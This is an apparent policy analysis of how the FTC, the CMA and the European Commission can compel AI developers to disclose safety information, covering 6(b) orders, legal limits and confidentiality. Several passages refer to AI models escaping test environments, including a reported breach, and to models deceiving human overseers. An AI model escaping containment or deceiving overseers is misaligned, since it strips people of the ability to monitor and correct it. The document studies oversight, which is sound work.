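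The case for asking first is stronger when the agency can compel answers later. If developers had refused to discuss computing power or partnerships, the CMA could have opened a formal market study, and their lawyers would have known this. This may explain some of the cooperation it received, although the published documents don't show how much. At the start, the CMA had ruled out examining alignment and the wider risks of advanced AI, so a developer that kept quiet about them had no reason to expect a compulsory request.

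## Compulsion: the US orders to AI companies

In January 2024, four months after the CMA published its report on foundation models, the FTC began studying some of the same companies. Like the CMA, it wanted to understand the partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies, but it used 6(b) orders, which the companies had to answer. In September 2025 it used the same power to ask seven companies about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies test them for harm to children.

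The chatbot study is the closest existing example of a compulsory market study aimed at AI safety, though neither it nor the partnerships study dealt with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. The partnerships study has ended in a public report, so readers can see what compulsion added.

### How a 6(b) study runs

The commissioners begin by voting on a resolution that sets out the subject. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, which started the chatbot study, listed the topics and gave as its reason media reports suggesting that some companies had released companion chatbots without adequately evaluating, monitoring and mitigating the effects on children's safety and privacy. It also authorised staff to use any compulsory tool the FTC has, including civil investigative demands.

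The FTC then chooses whom to question. For the partnerships study, it chose the three largest publicly reported deals (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic) and sent orders to the companies on both sides of each. The chatbot orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Microsoft and Anthropic did not receive one, although both offer chatbots. Federal paperwork rules require extra approval for orders to ten or more recipients, and both lists are shorter than that.

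Each order contains numbered questions, which the FTC calls specifications. The 2024 orders had five and the 2025 orders had 23, many with long lists of sub-questions. In both studies the companies had 45 days to respond.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the template for the chatbot orders, also sets an earlier deadline of 14 days, by which a company must tell staff whether it has all the information it needs to answer. If it doesn't, it must identify the questions it can't fully answer and name whoever has the missing information. In a study of frontier AI, this could give officials an early list of each model's outside evaluators.

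The company then has to arrange a meeting with FTC lawyers, and the FTC encourages it to propose narrower searches or different definitions that would still meet the agency's needs. Some narrowing is probably unavoidable, because one question in the chatbot order covers every occasion on which a user's message broke a company's rules, which could mean millions of entries for a popular chatbot. These negotiations are private, so the published order shows the most the FTC asked for, but not necessarily what it accepted.

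The company then files its special report, and an official who prepared it or supervised its preparation must swear to it. If the company can't answer a question fully, it must provide the information it has and explain what is missing and why. If it withholds documents as legally privileged, it must list them in enough detail for staff to assess the claim.

Section 6(b) refers only to reports and written answers, but both AI orders also demanded documents. Those demands make a study more like an investigation than the statute's wording suggests. In the chatbot order, "document" includes drafts, chat messages and work-related material on employees' own devices, so it could cover an engineer's warning to a colleague. Neither order called for oral testimony.

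The penalty for failing to file is small, at most $698 a day (Code of Federal Regulations, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The maximum rose from $680 in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) but was not increased for inflation in 2026. The Federal Maritime Commission, another agency, explained that the White House budget office had told it to keep the 2025 levels (Federal Register, 2026).

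At $698 a day, a company that ignored a 6(b) order for a year would owe about $255,000. By comparison, a company that violates a final FTC order can face a penalty of $53,088 per violation. The daily penalty alone would not persuade a large AI developer to answer a 6(b) order. The FTC's ability to go to court matters more, because a company that defies a judge risks being held in contempt. A company that files a false report also faces penalties under federal law.

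At the end of an inquiry, staff may write a public report, and the commissioners vote on whether to release it. In the cover letter to the 2024 orders, FTC secretary Tabor (2024) promised companies ten days' notice before the agency disclosed anything they had marked confidential. She also said the agency would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

### What the partnership documents added

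The basic facts about the three partnerships were public before the study. By the time it ended, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. All three investors are cloud providers, which rent out computing power, and the developers had agreed to spend billions of dollars on their services. But it was less clear how much influence the investors had gained and what else each side had promised.

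The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reproduces the five questions in an appendix. The FTC asked for:

1. every agreement between the partners, including side letters, and each strategic reason for the deal
2. the nature and extent of each company's influence over its partner, including over product launches, prices and hiring, with the dates and subjects of regular meetings
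3. analyses of the deal's impact prepared for senior managers
4. senior managers' documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and competition in cloud computing and generative AI
5. anything the company had given to another government, including a foreign one, in a related inquiry

The 45 days ended around mid-March 2024, but the companies kept providing information until September. The FTC published the staff report on 17 January 2025. The table compares some of its findings with what was already public.

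| Subject | Already public | What company documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and revenue | Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic; the press had reported revenue sharing | Some companies saw a full takeover of the developer as possible, while others were less receptive |
| Consultation and exclusivity | Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had held an observer seat on its board | At least one investor had a right to advance notice of important decisions; at least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own service |
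| Cloud spending | Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion to Google's | One investor put the cloud commitment first in a list of strategic reasons for its partnership |
| Access to models | Microsoft's chief executive had said that it could continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared | At least one investor had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them |
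| Sensitive business data | Microsoft was to keep receiving information from OpenAI after giving up its board seat | At least one investor could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends |

The documents were most useful when they showed a company's private reasoning. At least one company had said publicly that its investment was separate from the developer's commitment to buy its cloud services, and that different teams had handled the two. But the internal documents suggested to FTC staff that several of the companies saw the investments and cloud commitments as linked. Staff did not say whether the company that had made the public claim was among them. If an agency had relied on voluntary answers, companies would probably have repeated what they had said in public.

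The evidence on computing power shows a similar contrast. Participants in the CMA's voluntary review had complained that larger companies tended to get it first. The FTC obtained evidence from the suppliers, whose private admissions are better evidence than complaints from customers who want more. One cloud provider had written internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity.

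One contract term is also relevant to safety, although staff discussed it only as a competition issue. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A developer with such a contract might find it harder to test a risky model on a small group of its own customers first. Someone who read only the developer's published safety policy would not know about this constraint.

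Even compulsory orders left gaps in what the FTC and the public learned. Staff found that some discounts to AI developers were much larger than publicly advertised ones, but couldn't compare them with discounts that other customers had negotiated privately, because the FTC hadn't asked about those. Readers of the staff report also often learn only that a term applied to "at least one" of the three partnerships.

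Staff also wrote that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They said that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from companies outside the study.

### The dispute over drawing conclusions

In Section 5 of the report, staff listed three "areas to watch". The partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for others to get, make it costly for a developer to change its cloud provider, and give the investors technical and business information that their rivals lacked. All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, but two objected to Section 5.

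Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called Section 5 of the study speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He accepted that a fast-moving industry might call for a quick study, and he found the description of the partnerships valuable. But the study covered only three partnerships and finished within a year, so he thought it could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future, or even about the partnerships themselves.

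Holyoak joined his statement and also wrote her own, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025). She agreed that the report gave a more detailed picture of the deals than was previously available, and suggested that a future study could look at whether contracts between AI companies include terms that lead to restrictions on free speech in consumer products. As her proposal illustrates, the commissioners choose what to study, and another majority might have chosen very different questions for the same five companies.

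Ferguson had a good point about competition, because whether Microsoft's deal with OpenAI hurts other developers depends partly on what they can buy elsewhere, and the FTC had not sent those developers any orders. Staff had conceded this, so they wrote of "potential lock-in effects" and warned that they had not analysed the impact on competition. Lina Khan, then the chair, was less cautious. She said in the FTC press release that the report "sheds light on how partnerships by big tech firms can create lock-in", and her quoted remarks left out the staff's warning.

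His objection would carry less weight against a study of dangerous abilities in a particular model. If a developer's own tests show that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, officials can conclude that the model is dangerous without surveying the whole industry. They would need wider evidence before saying the same about other developers' models. A study confined to facts about the past would also be safer from criticism, but the reason to study severe risks early is to assess harm that hasn't happened yet.

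### The chatbot study

Eight months later Ferguson, by then chairman, used the same tool for the chatbot study, which the FTC announced on 11 September 2025 after a 3-0 vote. Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* noted that the Commission was without two Democratic members, whom President Trump had removed earlier in the year.

The study followed reports of serious harm. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) opened with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself that April. He left long records of conversations with ChatGPT in which his suicidal thoughts had allegedly developed. Holyoak, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), was concerned by reports that employees might have warned their own companies. The study shows that commissioners will vote to examine AI safety when children have apparently come to harm, but it doesn't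 show that they would do so for a danger that exists only in test results.

Under the order, a companion product is any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment. This definition includes most general chatbots, not only apps that offer an artificial friend. The order also covers products that a company is still developing or plans to release in the United States.

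Many of the questions depend on the phrase "negative impact", which the FTC defined broadly as any actual or potential adverse effect related to a product's outputs, use, design or software. A company therefore can't leave out an effect merely because nobody has suffered it yet.

Two groups of questions deal with the period before release. The FTC asked each company to describe, and to document:

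- how it trained, attacked and audited each product, and the underlying model if it had built the model itself
- its standards for release, including the measurements and thresholds it used
- how it decided which harmful effects to monitor
- each assessment it made, with the version, the harmful effects it found and the expertise of the people involved
- every safeguard it considered or tested, whether it used the safeguard and, if not, why not
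- the job title of the person who approved the release

The company must answer many of these questions again for each updated version whose features, abilities, accuracy or reliability differed materially from before. This suits AI products, which can change a good deal between versions while keeping the same name.

The question about unused safeguards is especially valuable, and it nearly requires what Kolt and colleagues proposed. If engineers had suggested ending a conversation after repeated mentions of suicide, and managers had refused because users would spend less time on the app, the company would have to disclose the proposal and the reason for rejecting it.

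The FTC asked how companies watch for harmful effects after a chatbot's release, whether through software, human reviewers or complaints. It asked which safeguards each company had added or removed, and for the results of any tests of new safeguards. It asked for details of each output that the company itself had associated with a harmful effect, including how the company responded. It also asked for monthly complaint counts and for research, from any period, on possible links between a chatbot and harm.

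The orders include a useful check on companies that define harm too narrowly. Each company must report on the ten most common subjects of complaint, other than technical faults, that it doesn't already treat as negative impacts. If many parents complained that a chatbot discouraged their children from seeing friends, the company would have to report on it even if its safety team had never considered the problem.

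The FTC also demanded all documents relating to employees' and contractors' concerns about harmful effects or safeguards, along with the company's analysis and any response it considered. These documents could reveal problems that workers noticed but that never appeared in a formal assessment.

The companies' answers are not publicly known. As of early December 2026, nearly 15 months after the orders, there is no sign that the FTC has published any findings. In August 2026, the FTC's page for the study, *6(b) Orders to File Special Report*, showed only the title of the orders. The FTC may still have learned something, since it can use a study internally or keep working on it. The chatbot study is a good example of what to ask, but so far it provides no evidence of how candidly companies reply.

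It is also unclear what the FTC would do with the findings. In an interview reported in *FTC's Meador sees 'real harm' to kids from AI chatbots* (Miller and Kowarski, 2025), Meador said that the potential harm to children was particularly acute but that the agency should avoid regulating an entire industry in advance. Someone with both views could support a study and then prefer to act on it through cases against individual companies.

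### Which questions would work for severe risks

One way to test the FTC's chatbot questions is to apply them to an incident they were not written for, such as the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Suppose the FTC had sent OpenAI the same questions about the models that escaped, changing only the definitions that limit the questions to companion chatbots.

The questions about standards for release would need little other change. The answers would show whether OpenAI had set a threshold for escape attempts and who could approve a model that crossed it. The question about rejected safeguards might reveal whether anyone had proposed cutting the test environment off from the internet, and why the company had decided against it. The question about employees' concerns could reveal the most, because an engineer may have worried about the environment before any model escaped.

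The questions about complaints would produce nothing about the escape, because no customer was involved. The FTC would also have to rewrite the question about individual harmful outputs to cover it. The chatbot order defines an output as something a product communicates to a user, and a user as a person in the United States who visits the product through an app or browser, so a model's attack on a server during a test wouldn't count as an output.

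Internal use is another gap. A model that OpenAI was preparing for release in ChatGPT would arguably count as a product in development, but one that it kept for its own research would not. The FTC could close much of this gap by asking about models instead of products, and about anything a model does instead of what it tells a user. Writing such an order in full would take more than new definitions, but officials could start from the existing orders.

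Other questions make sense only because the FTC already knew what kind of harm it was looking for. It asked how often chatbots produced sexual material for minors, how companies estimate a user's age, and how long users in each age group spend in conversation. It also asked for the 25 most popular characters in each age group and the instructions that shape their behaviour. These questions are among the most precise in the order, which makes evasive answers easier to spot. Officials can compare seven companies' figures for minutes per day much more easily than seven descriptions of a testing programme.

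Officials asking about severe risks would therefore lose some of that precision. They could recover part of it by naming the dangers they already have in mind, such as help with biological weapons, offensive cyber abilities or deception of human overseers, and asking for the score on every test of each. That wouldn't help with an ability nobody expected. Monthly counts are also less useful for rare events. A rise in complaints about self-harm from 400 in March to 900 in April probably means something has changed, but if a company recorded no escapes in either month, officials still wouldn't know how close the model had come to escaping.

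The FTC could also reuse some questions from the partnerships order. The request for analyses prepared for senior managers could cover dangerous abilities instead of competition. Those analyses would show what executives knew when they approved a release, which may be less than their engineers knew. The question about influence between partners could reveal whether an investor had pressed a developer to launch sooner.

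The most useful of the FTC's five questions might be the shortest, which asked each company for everything it had given other governments in related inquiries. Some AI developers give governments early access to their models, and they may tell different officials different things. With copies of all those answers, the FTC could look for inconsistencies without understanding every technical detail.

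However, the FTC required companies to answer only from information in their possession or control, and didn't ask them to run new tests. A developer that had never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons could truthfully reply that it had no results. Officials would learn that the developer hadn't tested for this, but nothing new about what the model could do.

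## Limits on what can be demanded and published

A developer can only report what it knows. The law also limits what an authority may demand and what it may do with the answers. Courts have mostly let authorities ask broad questions, as long as they stay within their remit and, in Europe, explain their requests. The rules on publication are stricter and cause particular problems in an industry with only a handful of companies.

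### Asking out of curiosity

The leading ruling on 6(b) orders is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered 20 salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and a federal appeals court had backed the order. The companies filed reports on how they had complied. About four years later the FTC demanded much more detailed reports, with prices and terms of sale going back to 1944, although it had no evidence that anyone had resumed the old practices. Morton Salt and International Salt refused and called the demand a "fishing expedition".

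In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's demand for information, even assuming for the sake of argument that it was a fishing expedition. Justice Robert Jackson compared the FTC to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. He wrote that a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court had been stricter in 1924, when it required the FTC to show some ground for demanding tobacco companies' business correspondence.

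The FTC could probably order every large AI developer to list each time since January that a model escaped its test environment. Testing falls within Section 6(b), the question covers a defined event and period, and the answers are directly relevant to a study of safeguards. An order for "everything relating to safety" would be easier to challenge as indefinite, because at an AI company that could include most of the engineers' email.

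A company that thinks an order goes too far has to raise this with the FTC before it can expect help from a judge. Morton Salt and International Salt had instead argued only that the FTC had no power to issue the orders, and the Court thought they could have obtained any reasonable changes from the FTC.

One of the salt companies warned that if it lost, the FTC might order car makers to file "reports" that included actual cars. The Court replied that the FTC's power would stop well short of that. A trained model isn't a report either, so the same reasoning should stop an agency from using a 6(b) order to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

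### The ten-person rule

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency also needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more "persons", a term that includes companies. The regulations, in eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), apply this rule to both voluntary and compulsory questions. If an agency skips the clearance, the recipients don't have to answer.

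Clearance by the budget office can take most of a year. In September 2013, the FTC proposed a study of companies that buy patents to demand payment from alleged infringers. It had to publish two notices and invite comments on each. The budget office approved the study in August 2014, according to ATM Marketplace's *FTC proposed patent troll study gets go-ahead from OMB* (2014). As an independent agency, the FTC can override a refusal by the budget office, but it still has to go through the process.

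Frontier AI has few enough developers that the FTC can usually send orders to fewer than ten companies, as it did in both of its AI studies. But counting the recipients is harder than it looks.

The regulations count everyone who receives the questions within 12 months, including separately incorporated subsidiaries that a parent company is likely to pass them to. In the FTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2021), a notice about its regular survey of cigarette makers, the agency estimated that ten orders could count as 15 persons. An AI developer with separate companies for research, cloud services and consumer products could count as several persons.

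The regulations also presume that questions addressed to all or a substantial majority of an industry involve ten or more persons. If only six companies make frontier models, an order to all six could trigger this presumption. The FTC could probably rebut it by showing that the order went to only six companies, although a company that wanted to delay might still raise the point.

The limit becomes an obstacle when officials want to question others who deal with the developers, such as cloud providers, outside evaluators and businesses that use the models. Officials could put different questions to each group, because the rule applies to identical questions. They could also ask follow-up questions, since the regulations exempt questions to a single person and non-standard questions that clarify earlier answers.

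The exemption also covers investigations of particular companies, but not general inquiries into an industry. An official who wants to question 15 companies quickly therefore has a reason to open investigations, although companies have more reason to be guarded in an investigation than in a general inquiry.

### Giving reasons

Regulation 1/2003 requires the European Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of a compulsory request for information, so that the company and the EU courts can judge whether the information is necessary.

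In 2011, the European Commission sent several cement makers it suspected of restricting competition a very long questionnaire about transactions in 12 member states over ten years. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision requiring this information in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), because its statement of reasons was too brief, vague and generic for companies to tell what the Commission suspected and why it needed so much information. The Court accepted that an authority may know little at the start of an investigation. But the Commission had inspected cement companies more than two years earlier and had already sent other requests, so it could have been more specific.

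The victory came late for the cement companies, because the Commission had already closed the case in 2015 for lack of evidence.

In a sector inquiry, the Commission would still have to say what it was examining and how its questions would help, even though it would have no suspected company to describe. It might struggle to justify a request for AI developers' scores on tests of deception, because it would need to connect deception to competition. A sentence about why trustworthy AI matters would probably not be enough.

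This duty is easy for an authority to meet if it knows what it is looking for. It is harder to meet in exploratory work on new dangers, where officials may want to ask broad questions because they can't yet say which details matter.

### Companies abroad

British officials have a further problem because several leading developers have their headquarters in the United States. The CMA faced a similar problem when it investigated suspected collusion among car manufacturers over the recycling of old vehicles. It demanded information from BMW and Volkswagen, including the parent companies in Germany. The parents argued that the CMA had no power to compel a foreign company to hand over documents held abroad. They won in the lower courts in 2023, but the English Court of Appeal sided with the CMA in January 2024. It reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to let a company escape an investigation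 into conduct affecting Britain by keeping its documents in another country.

The ruling concerned Section 26 of the Competition Act 1998, which the CMA uses to investigate suspected breaches of competition law. The CMA compels evidence for market studies under a differently worded statute, so the court did not decide how far those powers reach. Parliament dealt with this in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the CMA send notices demanding evidence for market studies to companies abroad that do business in the UK.

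An American developer that sells subscriptions in Britain would therefore find it hard to argue that it was beyond the CMA's reach. The CMA would have some leverage to collect a penalty from a developer with a London office, but a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model online and has no British staff or assets could probably ignore the CMA.

### Privilege and self-incrimination

Companies can withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. American privilege generally covers in-house lawyers, but in EU competition cases the Court of Justice protects only communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe. An AI company might therefore be able to withhold an in-house lawyer's memo about a failed safety test from American authorities but have to give it to the European Commission.

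Privilege covers legal advice but not the facts behind it. If a model broke into a server on 3 May, its developer can't keep the date secret by mentioning it in an email to a lawyer. Reports that mix facts with advice cause disputes. After a 2019 theft of customer data from the American bank Capital One, a security firm investigated at the direction of the bank's outside lawyers. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the firm's report, finding that the bank would have commissioned a very similar one for business reasons anyway. AI developers that commission incident reports through a law firm could also be ordered to hand them over.

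The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Morton Salt* that corporations have no constitutional immunity from self-incrimination, so companies can't refuse to answer on that ground. The Court had already held in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946) that officers couldn't use their own immunity to withhold corporate records.

The European Commission can demand facts and existing documents even if they help to prove a breach of competition law, but it can't make a company admit to the breach. In Britain, by contrast, the CMA can't use its market powers to compel anything that a person could withhold in a civil court.

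These limits protect little of what an overseer of frontier AI would ask about. The overseer could ask how many times a model left its test environment, which is a question of fact. Asking whether the developer's precautions were inadequate is closer to requesting a confession, but officials could probably work out the answer from the number.

### A demand as retaliation

Recipients can challenge a demand for its purpose as well as for its breadth or vagueness. In the United States, an agency breaks the law if it sends a demand to punish someone for what they have said. Federal judges temporarily blocked an FTC demand for this reason in 2025.

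In 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors the news media, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's social network X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. Several large companies then paused their advertising there. In May 2025 the FTC, by then under Andrew Ferguson, sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand as part of an inquiry into whether advertisers had illegally colluded in boycotts.

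The Federal Trade Commission's demand to Media Matters was 16 pages long and covered 20 categories of information. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the demand sought details of the group's editorial process and all its communications with anyone connected to certain organisations that rate websites for misinformation or hate speech. It did not describe the suspected violation or cite the relevant law, although the statute requires both.

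A district judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that the FTC had probably sent it to retaliate for the group's reporting. In October the appeals court voted two to one to keep the injunction in place while the FTC appealed. The majority pointed to two years of lawsuits and official demands against the group, and noted that Ferguson had hired senior staff who had publicly insulted the group.

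The FTC withdrew its demand for information from Media Matters on 16 April 2026, three days after the appeals court heard arguments. According to MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026), the FTC said it no longer needed the information because it had settled with three advertising agencies. Media Matters (2026) said the FTC was trying to avoid another damaging ruling. The two sides settled, and the case ended on 4 May. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), which its editors continue to update, reports that the FTC agreed never to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand.

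The appeals court therefore never gave a final ruling on whether the demand was retaliation. The FTC also withdrew its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, two companies that rate news sites. NewsGuard had already handed over more than 41,000 pages. Its own case against the FTC continued, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* describes a later hearing about the harm NewsGuard had suffered.

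Most AI developers would find it hard to challenge an FTC demand in court as early as Media Matters did. Companies normally cannot do so until the FTC asks a court to enforce the demand. The appeals court made an exception because Media Matters was already suffering harm to its speech, and it stressed that the facts were presumably unique. A question about failed safeguards would also look much less like an attack on someone's opinions than a question about a journalist's sources does.

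But AI companies and safety researchers do argue in public about government policy. If an official denounced a developer for its views and the FTC sent it an unusually broad demand a month later, the developer's lawyers would have a recent example to cite. Non-profit evaluators may have another argument. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a non-profit could challenge a state's subpoena for its donors' identities in federal court before a state court had ordered it to comply (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026). An official who only wants an evaluator's test results can avoid this problem by not asking for donors' identities.

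### What an authority may publish

The FTC can publish what it considers in the public interest, except trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Its notice about cigarette makers lists costs, sales statistics, formulas, manufacturing processes and customer names as examples of information to protect. Section 21(d) of the FTC Act also bars the agency from presenting study results in a way that indirectly reveals confidential information. If a company marks something confidential and the FTC disagrees, the company can go to court to stop the agency from publishing it.

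A failed safety test is less obviously commercial information, but American courts have interpreted "commercial" broadly in cases about public access to government records. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit held that manufacturers had a commercial interest in health and safety data from trials of artificial eye lenses because they needed the data to get permission to sell the lenses. An AI developer could make a similar argument about tests it uses to decide whether to release a model.

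Under Part 9 of Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA may not disclose information it has obtained about an existing business unless an exception applies. An official who breaks this rule can go to prison for up to two years. The exceptions are fairly generous, and allow the CMA to disclose information with the company's consent, for criminal proceedings, or to carry out its own functions, which include publishing reports on markets.

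Before it discloses anything, the CMA has to consider whether disclosure would be against the public interest, whether it might significantly harm a company's legitimate business interests, and how far disclosure is necessary for the CMA's purpose. So the CMA can sometimes publish a damaging figure and name the company if readers couldn't otherwise follow its reasoning.

Both authorities try to avoid this choice by removing details. They can redact a figure, replace it with a range, leave out the company's name or combine several companies' answers into a total or an average. This works well for a market with 200 restaurants but badly for frontier AI.

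### When an average gives the answer away

Suppose three developers report how many times in a year a model got past a safeguard during testing. Developer A reports 12, B reports 18 and C reports 90. The authority publishes only the average, 40.

Any reader can multiply the average by three to get the total, 120. If A and B have already published their own figures, the reader can subtract them to find C's. If only A has published, B can still work out C's figure. Even if nobody has published anything, B can subtract its own 18 from the total and know that C's figure is at most 102, a limit only 13% above the true figure.

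Statistical agencies have a test for this, often called the p-percent rule. They withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure too closely:

total − largest − second-largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

In the example, the left side is 120 − 90 − 18 = 12. If the agency sets p at 15, the right side is 13.5, so the agency would withhold the total.

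If four more developers each report 10, the total rises to 160, and B can work out only that C's figure is no higher than 142. C's figure is therefore much better protected among seven companies than among three, as long as the others keep their figures confidential. If A and the four new developers publish theirs, B can again calculate C's exactly. An authority therefore finds it harder to protect the remaining companies' figures when most of the industry publishes voluntarily.

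Leaving out a company's name may not hide its identity. The description "a developer that designs its own chips", for example, fits very few companies. But removing every detail that might identify a company can leave little information, as the repeated use of "at least one" in the FTC's partnerships report shows.

An average is also the wrong number for judging severe risks, because the worst case matters most. An average price is useful to customers, but an average of 40 failures could mean that all three developers had 40 or that one had 120 and the others had none. Publishing a range for each unnamed company, such as two developers below 25 and one above 75, would at least warn readers of an outlier. The authority should also publish failure rates where it can, since C might turn out to be the most careful of the three if it ran ten times as many tests.

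### Results that are dangerous to publish

Some test results would be dangerous to publish even if the company had no objection. An evaluator might record the exact questions that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, and anyone who read the record could repeat them. Publishing only the score is less dangerous, but a hostile government could still use a very high score to decide which model to steal.

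The confidentiality rules mainly protect companies, but they also leave authorities room to withhold material such as a description of a dangerous flaw. The FTC publishes only what it thinks is in the public interest, and the CMA has to consider whether disclosure would be against the public interest. An authority can keep the description secure, but its staff can't fix the flaw, so the harder task is getting the information to people who can.

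One answer is tiered disclosure, in which each group receives only the information it needs. The table shows how this might work after an inquiry and what current law appears to allow.

| Who receives it | What they might receive | Under the FTC's rules | Under the CMA's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Types of failure, ranges, and whether developers have fixed the problem | Allowed without trade secrets or confidential commercial information | Allowed if it serves the CMA's functions and the CMA has considered the harm |
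| Other developers | A warning about a shared weakness, without instructions for exploiting it | Allowed if it gives away nothing confidential, or if the company consents | Allowed on the same terms as publication, or if the company consents |
| A security body | The full technical record | Allowed for law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality; others would probably need the company's consent | Allowed for the intelligence services; more limited for others |

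Security bodies are the most important ones to share information about frontier AI with, but the law on disclosure suits them least. In the United States, the bodies that best understand a flaw in a model may be technical ones with no law enforcement role. In Britain, a 2008 counterterrorism law lets anyone give information to the intelligence services for their work, regardless of other restrictions. The Competition and Markets Authority could use it to share information with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

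The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is in a weaker position because it is part of a government department and has no statutory powers of its own. The CMA could probably show it evidence to get help with the CMA's own inquiry, but would have more difficulty sharing evidence just because the institute would find it useful. A legislature could solve this in a sentence or two by naming the bodies that may receive safety information and requiring them to keep it confidential.

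Officials can also look at sensitive material without taking a copy. In 2020 Facebook objected to a European Commission request that would have included employees' private information. The President of the EU's General Court ordered that the most sensitive documents go into a virtual data room, where a few Commission officials could examine them with Facebook's lawyers present. A similar arrangement for dangerous test results would reduce the risk of a leak, but it would slow officials down when comparing several developers.

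Developers may doubt any promise of secrecy. Congressional committees can obtain confidential material from the FTC, which must tell the company about the request but can't refuse it. An authority that collected the worst findings of every leading laboratory would also be an attractive target for spies.

### Writing less down

Companies may react to compulsory demands by keeping fewer records. An engineer who expects a government lawyer to read her messages might raise a concern in person instead. Over time the authority would obtain more documents, but they would contain less information, and the company might lose track of its own problems.

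There is good evidence that organisations avoid creating material that they might have to hand over. In the Media Matters case, the appeals court accepted that the group had reasonably changed its behaviour to do this. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the lengths to which the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had deleted employees' chats after 24 hours by default, and had taught staff to avoid certain words and to copy lawyers into sensitive emails.

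The usual reply is that AI developers can't work without records. Hundreds of people may contribute to one model, and they need to know which version failed which test before they can fix it. Software that logs tests automatically also produces much of the record. A developer that stopped keeping these logs would damage its own research.

This reply is convincing for test results and logs, but less so for opinions. A company can build an excellent model without any written record that an engineer thought managers were releasing it too soon. The FTC sought such records when it asked about employees' concerns in its chatbot orders, and they are probably the easiest to lose.

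Authorities can limit the damage. Once a company receives a demand, destroying relevant records can be a crime. In 2024 the FTC and the Department of Justice announced that they would spell out the duty to preserve disappearing messages. An authority can also ask how a company records safety concerns and how long it keeps those records, which would reveal a sudden change in policy. A legislature could go further and require developers to keep specified records, such as each dangerous-capability test and who approved a release, but it would be much harder to require engineers to write down their doubts.

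## Existing records and new tests as evidence of risk

A market study mostly collects facts that companies have already recorded, such as petrol retailers' past prices and suppliers' contracts. The authority has to get these records from every company, put them into the same format and work out what they show together.

AI developers keep records too, including logs of what their agents did and scores from the tests they chose to run. But if nobody has tested whether a model can, for example, help an amateur make a pathogen more infectious, the developer has no results to hand over. Someone has to run the test first, and experts may then disagree about what the result means.

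Competition authorities sometimes create new evidence as well. They ask customers in surveys what they would do if prices rose by 5%, and in a market study the CMA can require a business to supply estimates and forecasts. But this evidence usually supplements a large body of records, whereas tests are often the main evidence about the most severe risks from AI.

### What a test result leaves open

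Two evaluators who test the same model may get very different scores, which doesn't happen when two officials look up the same price. One evaluator may test the version that customers use, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests, while the other tests a version without that training. They may also give the model different tools or a different number of attempts.

The number of attempts can change the result completely. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

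1 − 0.95ⁿ

A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. One evaluator could therefore report that the model almost always fails and another that it usually succeeds, and both would be right. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can retry. A criminal can try 20 times against an unmonitored server, but not if the first failure sets off an alarm.

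A test can find no failures simply because it had too few runs. If a model tries to leave its test environment in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no attempts. A developer whose agents carry out a million tasks a month needs to rule out much lower rates, which takes far more than 100 runs.

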